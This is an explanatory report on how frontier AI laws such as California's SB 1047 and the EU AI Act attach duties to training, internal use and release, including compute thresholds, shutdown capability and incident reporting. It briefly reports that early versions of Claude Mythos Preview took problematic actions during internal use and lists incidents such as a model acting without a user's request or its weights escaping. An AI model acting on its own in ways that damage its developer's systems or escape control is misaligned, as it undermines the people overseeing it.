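# Legal obligations triggered by training a frontier AI model and by releasing it

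## How a model gets from planning to release, and where a law can attach

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time, such as the largest models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Since 2023, the European Union, China, the US federal government and several US states have adopted or debated rules for companies that build or offer powerful AI models. The rules differ as much in when they apply as in what they require. Some duties begin when a company plans or starts a training run. Others begin when its staff start using the model, and many begin only when somebody outside the company gets access.

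A legal duty's trigger is the event that makes it apply. For a model that is eventually sold to the public, the trigger mostly affects when the duty starts, because every step up to release eventually happens. For a withheld model, meaning a trained model that nobody outside the developer can use, the trigger can determine whether the developer owes the duty at all.

### The stages

The developer of a frontier model first decides roughly how large the model should be and how much data to train it on, then builds data centers or reserves capacity in someone else's. Few developers can afford this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) found that only a few companies were capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

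Pre-training comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and pre-training adjusts them gradually as computers run an enormous amount of data through the model. The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer keeps adjusting the same numbers, using example answers, human ratings and graded exercises, until the model follows instructions and declines certain requests.

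Developers test the model throughout. They save copies of the unfinished model, known as snapshots, and check them for bad behavior and for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. Some also give outside testers, including government bodies, access to the model.

The company may then deploy the model internally, which means using it for the company's own work beyond training and testing that model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from development by whether the system is already doing useful work. Staff might have it write the company's software, analyze experiments or help build the next model. The version they use can be riskier than any version customers will get, because companies sometimes run "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission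 to change code or launch training runs.

Developers can release a model to different degrees. A limited release gives access only to selected partners. Public access usually means an app or programming interface that lets anyone send requests while the weights stay on the developer's servers, so the developer can still change the model or switch it off. Publishing the weights is the last step, and the developer cannot undo it because people who have downloaded an open-weight model keep their copies. A developer can also release the same model in more than one way. Anthropic released one model as Claude Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, for a small number of trusted partners.

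### One model's path

In practice the stages overlap, and an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a well-documented case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the model, reports that early signs during training pointed to very strong abilities. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour review of the model's behavior before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. The review was meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. An early version then went into internal use on February 24, 2026.

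That version came before the final snapshot, which most of the report's evaluations cover, so employees were already working with Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still developing it. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available and would give it only to a limited set of partners, solely for defensive security work. The company also reported that early versions had taken a few problematic actions during internal use, before any release.

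Mythos Preview spent six weeks in internal deployment and then went only to a few partners. The limited release is unusual, but internal use beforehand is common. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, quotes Anthropic's account of deploying several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use throughout late-stage training, with more and more staff using them. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch in 2023. They think the gap has shortened since, though companies often don't disclose it. They also think it could widen again because a company whose model speeds up AI research may not want to hand that advantage to its competitors, in which case internal use can become permanent.

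### Why legislators count computation

A legislature that wants duties to begin before a model is trained can base them on how much computation the developer plans to use, which the developer knows at least roughly in advance. The legislature is worried about dangerous abilities, but nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. Developers often discover them only after training, and sometimes only after deployment. The number of users cannot trigger early duties either, because a model has no users before release.

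Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed.

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for using training compute in law. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it before release. The calculation costs little, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without learning trade secrets. Models that use more compute cost more to train, so a high threshold spares small companies. Compute is also related to a model's ability. As developers use more of it, prediction errors fall fairly regularly, and lower error tends to come with greater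 ability.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2025 US Senate bill also use 10^26.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for risk and want it used only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14% in the cases they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Those figures are from 2024, and developers have since put far more computation into post-training. By contrast, a recital of the EU Act, a passage that explains the binding text, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of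 synthetic data.

Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that developers can get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers, so an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Regulators also rely on developers' own figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no jurisdiction among those it studied with an independent technical way to check them.

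These are good reasons not to treat 10^25 or 10^26 as a measure of danger, but weaker reasons to stop using compute to trigger legal obligations, because no better indicator of a model's abilities is available when training begins.

### Training, use and release as triggers

A law can attach a duty to training, to use or to release, and each of these covers more than one possible event.

A training-related duty might apply when the company plans a large run, when it starts one, when the running total of compute passes the threshold, or when the run ends. Heim and Koessler note that Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about planned and ongoing work as well as completed training. Ansari describes the existing thresholds as imposing obligations when training is complete, which is later than the order's first obligations applied.

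The start of use is the hardest of the three to pinpoint, because a model can gradually go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone making an identifiable decision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both refer to a decision to use a model "extensively internally", but Kwon and Casper found that neither statute defines "extensively".

Release is easier to see, but the laws define it differently. Both of those state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, while the Senate bill refers to access outside the developer's custody. The EU Act uses placement on the market, which means making the model available in the Union for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Giving Mythos Preview to partner organizations looks like deployment under the state definition, even though the public never got access.

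The event that makes a company subject to a law can differ from the event that triggers a particular duty under it. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model above the compute threshold, but it does not have to publish a transparency report about that model until it deploys it. If the company is also large enough, it must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use on a regular schedule. A company that never deploys its model can therefore be subject to the law without ever having to publish a transparency report, which is one of the law's main duties.

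Coverage can also depend on the company's size, and when size is measured by revenue, it depends on sales. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory that has trained an enormous model but sells nothing may fall below that threshold. New York legislators have proposed a RAISE Act 2.0 that would instead cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), and a company can meet that test without selling anything.

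### Products and hazardous activities

The event a legislature picks depends a good deal on which older kind of law it has in mind. Product-safety law mostly applies once a product reaches the market. A badly designed heater endangers the public only after it is sold, and the sale is easy to observe because an inspector can buy a heater and test it. Law on hazardous activities applies earlier because the danger starts earlier. A reactor can contaminate its surroundings before its owner has sold any electricity, and a drug trial exposes patients long before a pharmacy stocks the drug. Kwon and Casper note that in the US, federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants, and drug companies submit their trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. They argue that AI law has largely inherited the product approach, including its assumptions that development is over before deployment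 begins and that risk comes from outside users. Mythos Preview fits neither assumption well, though people still disagree about whether cases like it justify duties from the first day of training.

### Where the laws and bills stood in December 2026

- EU AI Act: in force since August 1, 2024. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A 2026 amending package, the Omnibus, delayed other parts of the Act but not these duties, as the National Law Review notes.
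- China's Interim Measures for generative AI services: in force since August 15, 2023.
- California SB 1047: vetoed. Governor Gavin Newsom rejected it in September 2024, after both chambers had passed it.
- California SB 53: in force since January 2026. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.
- New York RAISE Act: enacted, not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register by the same day.
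- New York RAISE Act 2.0: proposed at the end of October 2026.
- Illinois SB 315: enacted, not yet in force. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The duties on safety frameworks and audits follow a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
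- US Executive Order 14110: revoked in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule that would have put its reporting duty on a regular footing, proposed in September 2024, never became final.
- US AI diffusion rule, an export-control measure of January 2025 that also covered model weights: the Commerce Department announced its rescission in May 2025.
- US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Senate bill: proposed on September 29, 2025, and not enacted.

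## California's SB 1047: duties before training and again before use or release

SB 1047 was a California bill that would have imposed one set of duties on developers before they trained a very large model and another before they used the model for real work or released it. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so the duties never took effect. The drafters had to choose what would trigger each duty, and they changed several of those triggers before the bill passed. The version sent to the governor, known as the enrolled text, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

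### Which models the bill covered

A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer calculated the cost itself, using average cloud prices at the start of training. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning counted as the new model's developer.

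From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the two compute figures every year. It could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models then were at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold, so the duties would have applied to models that nobody had built yet.

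A developer has to estimate both figures before the run starts. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected, in a letter to Wiener, that it is impractical to know before training whether a model will be covered. That seems overstated, because a company about to spend $100 million on computing has a budget for it, and Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends partly on developers being able to make this estimate. The bill had no rule for the harder case of a developer who plans a run below the threshold and then extends it past that point.

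The duties also extended to "covered model derivatives", meaning copies of a covered model that were unmodified, modified, combined with other software, or fine-tuned too little to count as a new model. Read literally, the definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a mistake, as the sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes any copy or modified version as a derivative.

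Nearly everything a developer had to do concerned "critical harm". The term meant any of the following, if a covered model or derivative caused it or materially enabled it:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
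- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it (one requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence);
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or if the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled it. The word "storage" matters for a withheld model, because somebody can steal weights that the developer has only stored.

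### Before training

Section 22603(a) listed what a developer had to do before beginning the initial training of a covered model. It had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, with cybersecurity that matched the risks, including attacks by sophisticated and well-resourced groups. It had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. And it had to write a safety and security protocol and then follow it. The protocol had to:

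- specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care not to produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them;
- identify a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives pose such a risk;
- explain how the tests deal with later modifications, and with the possibility that someone uses the model to create another covered model;
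- describe the conditions under which the developer would order a full shutdown;
- describe how the developer would meet its other obligations, and how it could change the protocol itself.

The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance. It had to publish the protocol with only the redactions reasonably needed to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. It also had to send the published version to the Attorney General, who could ask for the unredacted one. A final, much more open-ended paragraph required the developer to take reasonable care to adopt other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk.

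American courts already apply the "reasonable care" standard in negligence cases. The bill named some factors for applying it, none of them conclusive: how good the developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

Some items on the pre-training list make sense only after training begins. For instance, the developer had to review the protocol every year and publish any material change within 30 days. The sponsors' summary describes the whole list as applying before and during training, which is probably the fairest reading.

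These duties did not amount to a licensing requirement. The sponsors' question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, explains that developers assess their own models and need not wait for any agency's approval. A company with its security and shutdown arrangements in place could have published its protocol one day and started training the next. The enrolled text also contained no outright ban on training a model with dangerous abilities. It required the developer to take reasonable care that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and a company could argue that keeping a dangerous model under very tight security met that standard.

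### Full shutdown

A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of every covered model and derivative that the developer controlled. The developer needed this capability before training began, so it could have halted a run partway through. The developer would have decided whether to shut down under the conditions in its own protocol, and would have had to consider any disruption to critical infrastructure that a shutdown could cause.

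Legislators limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control only late in the process. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined full shutdown to include all copies and derivatives on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. If the duty had covered downloaded copies on other people's machines, no company could have published the weights of a covered model and complied.

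In June the Assembly privacy committee rewrote the definition. It explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, instead of into the model, and that downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. But as Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in August, the words "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, so the duty as written extended to covered models in anyone's hands. The practical gap was small, since an unmodified copy of a covered model was itself a derivative. The enrolled text applied the same words to covered models, and the sponsors confirmed in their summary that developers owed no shutdown duty for open-weight copies outside their control.

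### Before use or release

Developers had to meet the second group of duties before doing either of two things. One was making the model available for commercial or public use, or for use that would foreseeably become public. The other was using it for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model, apart from complying with the law.

Before either event, section 22603(b) required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could reliably trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, to the model. Section 22603(c) then prohibited either event if there was an unreasonable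 risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The bill never used the term "internal deployment", but the second trigger covered it. A developer could train and test its model freely, but it had to complete the assessment and put the safeguards in place before its engineers could write product code with the model. The exception for training applied only to "the covered model", so having the model help build its successor would also have counted as use. The exception also included the word "exclusively", so a company could not easily have argued that everyday work was exempt because it doubled as testing. Much less internal use would have triggered these duties than under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which use the word "extensively".

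If SB 1047 had been in force and Claude Mythos Preview had met its thresholds, the internal-use trigger would have required Anthropic to have the assessment, test records and safeguards in place before February 24, 2026, when an early version went into internal use. If release had been the only trigger, Anthropic would have had until the limited release in April. A separate provision gave developers 30 days from first use or release to send the Attorney General a signed compliance statement. That statement would have been due by March 26, also before the public announcement.

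Earlier drafts were less clear about internal use. In February the trigger was "commercial, public, or widespread use", and the draft did not define "widespread". The June committee text required an assessment before any use, but it prohibited only commercial or public use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so a company could arguably have kept using such a model internally. The enrolled text extended the prohibition to internal use, with an exception for reasonable evaluation. That exception resolved a complaint from Anthropic (2024), which wrote in July that the wording could be read as preventing outside testing of a model before the model had been tested.

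### What a withheld model would have owed

Under SB 1047, a company became a developer by training a covered model. Several duties applied to every developer, whatever it then did with the model. The table applies the enrolled text to three situations.

| Duty | Only trained and tested | Used internally, never released | Available for commercial or public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security, shutdown capability and safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
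| Annual re-evaluation of safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit, from 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment, test records, safeguards, attribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ban where the risk is unreasonable | No | Yes | Yes |
| First compliance statement, within 30 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual compliance statement | No | Unclear | Yes |
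| Keeping records for a set period | No clear period | No clear period | Yes |

The audit would have been the main outside check on a model that the developer had not released. Each year the developer would have had to hire an independent auditor, give it the unredacted material it needed, and publish a redacted copy of its report on the developer's compliance and internal controls. The public could then have learned something about how the company was handling the unreleased model.

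The bill required developers to report an incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and could involve a model acting on its own without a user's request, theft or escape of the weights, a critical failure of controls, or unauthorized use. All of these can happen during training. Anthropic had asked for 15 days, arguing that a shorter deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem, but the legislature kept 72 hours.

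The bill required annual compliance statements only while the model or a derivative remained in commercial or public use, or available for such use. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign each statement, which included an assessment of the critical harms that the model might cause and of the risk that the protocol would not prevent them. A company that writes its own software with a withheld model is arguably making commercial use of it. But elsewhere the bill distinguished a developer's own use from availability for commercial or public use, which suggests that internal use did not count. If it did not, the Attorney General would have received one statement soon after internal use began and no regular statements after that.

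The record-keeping rules have a similar gap. A developer had to keep its protocol, test records and audit reports for as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. A withheld model has no period of availability, so it is unclear how long its developer had to keep these records. This is odd because the Attorney General could ask for the full protocol and audit report whether or not the model was available.

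Whether or not a model had been released, the bill would also have prohibited developers from stopping employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punishing them for it. The same protection would have covered reports of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law.

Andreessen Horowitz objected that the bill bound developers "even if they never commercialize or sell" a model, whereas American technology regulation usually begins when a product reaches consumers. The firm also noted that the bill required no connection with California, such as doing business there. A law on sales can apply based on where the sale takes place, but a withheld model is never sold. The firm argued that developers could escape the bill by moving out of state.

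### Companies that rent out computing power

A separate section put duties on operators of large computing clusters, which the bill defined as closely networked machines that could in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run would pass 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator needed policies for identifying the customer, establishing how it paid, and assessing whether it intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these checks each time the customer used that much computing power again. It also had to keep its records for seven years, show them to the Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

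These checks applied only to training, not release. The February draft told operators to assess whether a customer intended to "deploy" a covered model, but the June committee text changed "deploy" to "train". Anthropic wanted the whole section removed because it duplicated federal requirements. The legislature kept the section, and in August Anthropic (2024) still listed it among its concerns. The checks covered only customers, so they would have missed a developer that trained in its own data center.

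### Penalties

The Attorney General would have enforced the bill by suing. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

A court could impose this fine only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. This standard is far lower than the one for critical harm, since a single injury could be enough. A developer that trained a model without any protocol would not have faced the fine if it caused none of these harms and posed no such risk or threat. For a withheld model, theft is probably the most realistic grounds for a fine. If poor security let someone steal the weights, the state could argue that the violation had caused "theft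 or misappropriation of property".

Besides the fine, the bill let the Attorney General ask a court for damages and an injunction (an order to do something or to stop) for any violation. Anthropic's August letter called this substantially narrower than the enforcement before harm in earlier versions, but still open to overreach. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, was less concerned. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* noted that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called high but reachable.

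The February draft had the opposite conditions, allowing injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent risk but setting no such condition on the fine. Anthropic had strongly opposed large penalties where no harm had occurred, yet its July proposal would have allowed enforcement against a company that failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, even before any harm occurred. The enrolled text was therefore more lenient on fines than Anthropic had asked for.

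Cluster operators that broke the customer rules faced smaller fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at a total of $10 million for related violations. Auditors that made material misrepresentations faced the same fines.

### From predicting danger to preparing for it

Under the February draft, developers first had to determine, before training a model, whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and an allowance for later modifications. A hazardous capability was one that would make it significantly easier to cause harms much like the critical harms in the final bill.

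Under the draft, a developer could make this determination in advance if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities or another model that already had a positive determination. The developer then had to certify its reasons, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division.

A developer that couldn't make the determination had to set up security, a shutdown capability and a protocol. It could not start training if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it tested the model and could try again to make the determination.

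By June the determination had become optional and had been renamed the "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce called it a catch-22, because a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it without first establishing that it was safe. A developer without the exemption could still train by accepting the full set of duties, so the Chamber was wrong to conclude that the bill stopped companies from training frontier models altogether, but its point about testing was sound. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some models from a bill whose premise was that all models above the threshold carry risk. The amendment answered the industry's complaint, but it also made every developer of a covered model subject to the duties.

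The committee also deleted the instruction to refrain from training, which could have barred a developer from starting a run because of its own prediction. Under the amended bill, the developer could train the model regardless of what it predicted, provided it had made the required preparations and taken reasonable care.

The committee also found a loophole in the old text, which exempted derivative models from most duties and counted an exact copy as a derivative, even when the copy belonged to the original developer. A company could therefore have trained a model, copied it to other machines and run the copy with few obligations. The new text made developers responsible for derivatives as well as the original.

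As the bill was amended, outside audits stopped depending on use or release, the reverse of what happened to testing. The June text required a certificate from an accredited auditor before use or release, starting in 2028. The enrolled text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit starting in 2026, so the audit would have covered even a model that its developer neither used nor released.

The last large set of changes came on August 15. Until then, developers had to identify in the protocol, before training, specific tests and results that would be sufficient to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. Anthropic had objected that a run can last several months and that a company can't describe every later test reproducibly before the run starts. Calvin gave much the same reason for the amendment, which would have developers choose a testing procedure before training and record the specific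 tests before use or release. The changes also replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division. Nidumolu reported for Reuters that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom six days after the changes. Amodei said they had greatly reduced the company's worries about innovation, though some provisions still seemed concerning or ambiguous.

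### The dispute over open-weight models

Under the enrolled text, a company could publish the weights of a covered model if it first carried out the assessment, took reasonable care over safeguards and found no unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers of open-weight models doubted they could meet those conditions. In June 2024, Meta executive Rob Sherman wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and required compliance with standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

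Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open software and models, made the argument in more detail. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose developer can't guarantee that no criminal will use it to type a ransom note. They considered it difficult, if not impossible, to certify in advance that a general-purpose tool would not contribute to a critical harm, particularly once other people had modified it. They also found "reasonable assurance" too vague, since the bill's only explanation was that the term did not mean full or practical certainty.

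Even the privacy committee, which supported the bill, shared some of the concern about modified models. It was unsure that a developer could take responsibility for every version fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the compute needed to train a covered model from scratch. As an example, it cited a leaked and possibly unreliable description of GPT-4 that put the model's training data at 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). OpenAI says 50 to 100 training examples are enough to start changing a model's behavior, and the committee estimated that these would total about 200,000 tokens. An outsider could therefore change a model noticeably with far less data than its original training used.

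Under SB 1047, a company was a developer only if it did the initial training of a covered model or a very large amount of fine-tuning. Andreessen Horowitz misread the bill when it argued that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law. The firm also argued that the bill would soon cover many startups because at least three existing models were above 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied only to further training of a model that was already covered, so the count didn't support the firm's claim.

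The sponsors replied that a company could publish any covered model after testing it and reasonably concluding that the model had no highly hazardous abilities. Wiener told a skeptical audience at the startup accelerator Y Combinator that he supported open source, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The August amendments partly addressed the critics' concerns. The $10 million minimum, which no agency could change, protected people who adapted models on a modest scale. Another amendment dealt with criminals who modify a safe model. The original developer would not be liable for the harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, because the developer would not have materially enabled it.

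Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of serious harm to open source as the bill went to the governor. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren raised the risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

The amendments dealt with the objections about shutdown and small-scale fine-tuning but could not remove the basic difference between open and closed releases. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model, all of which count toward reasonable care, while one that publishes them has to assume that somebody will strip out the safeguards. This would have made little difference for a model without dangerous abilities. But if a model could help build a biological weapon, the ban on unreasonable risk might have allowed closed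 access and prohibited publication. The critics were right that the bill would then have favored closed models, though it is hard to see how a rule about catastrophic risk could avoid this, since nobody can recall published weights.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

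He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether people deploy a system in a high-risk environment, involve it in critical decisions or give it sensitive data. In his view, the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions as long as a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their abilities are developing.

Newsom rejected some of the industry's other arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. In his message, he did not object to the shutdown duty, the treatment of open weights or the idea of duties before training. Still, his second criticism supports a later trigger, because where people will use a model and what decisions they will trust it with may not become clear until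 long after training. A model that never left the laboratory might have none of the features he listed.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor had found the bill both too weak and too strong, and that the governor's office had not offered this input while there was still time to amend the text. The first complaint is a little unfair, since a law based on actual risk could cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless large one. But such a law would be hard to apply before training. Wiener also warned that the veto left companies building extremely powerful AI with no binding restrictions from US policymakers.

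After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group to design a framework for frontier models (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A year later, he signed SB 53, Wiener's successor bill.

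## The EU duty to notify when a training run will cross the threshold

The EU AI Act's duty to notify can fall due before training begins, as several of SB 1047's duties would have, but it requires far less. Once a company knows that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP, it has two weeks to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive. It does not have to show that the model is safe or wait for an answer.

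The duty falls on the model's provider, which the Act defines as a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This definition clearly covers a company that plans to sell the model in Europe, but it is much less clear whether the duty also binds a developer that never intends to release its model.

### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

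Under Article 51, a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold counts as having high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

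The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these articles. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. It makes exceptions for models that do one narrow job, so the developer of a very large model that only forecasts the weather does not have to notify the Commission. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has said it will base enforcement on the guidelines.

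The Commission is not quite consistent about whether capabilities alone can trigger the duty to notify. According to the summary on its *Article 52* page, providers must notify when a model meets the compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities. The guidelines list only two triggers: passing 10^25 FLOP, and making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The law firm Steptoe explains that a modification is large enough if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Under the guidelines, a developer that catches up with the leading models using much less compute would not have to notify, and the Commission would have to discover the model and designate it.

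### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 requires notice without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks will usually start when the company learns that the model will meet the requirement, because companies rarely perform 10^25 operations without planning to. Recital 112, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces, explains that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training is complete whether the model will pass the threshold.

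In its guidelines, the European Commission goes further than the recital. It reasons that planning happens before the main pre-training run starts, so providers should estimate the total compute before then and notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. It also relaxes the standard of knowledge a little. Notice may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass 10^25 FLOP, whereas Article 52 refers to when this "becomes known". A provider could argue in court that a plan is not knowledge, since companies cancel and shrink training runs. That argument seems weak if the run was planned at several times the threshold, but better if it was planned right at it.

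A provider whose estimate is below the threshold still has to track its actual and expected compute, during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. This covers the case that SB 1047 left open, where a developer plans a smaller run and then extends it.

### What counts toward the total

Recital 111 covers all computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, not just pre-training. The guidelines turn this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and give some specific cases.

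Any computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts toward the threshold. Compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible also counts, including for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges models or starts from an existing model's weights, it adds the compute used to produce those weights.

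The Commission lists several things that a provider need not count:

- tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that do nothing to improve it;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, from which only the staff learn something;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade answers during post-training;
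- the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one;
- the repetition of some calculations to save memory.

The list does not mention the graded attempts at problems that a model generates during reinforcement learning in post-training. They should count, including the failed ones, by the same reasoning as the 100 samples. Counting them could take a model past the threshold late in its development. If a company uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and later decides to use another 3 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25. The two-week notice period starts when the company knows that, which may be months after pre-training ended.

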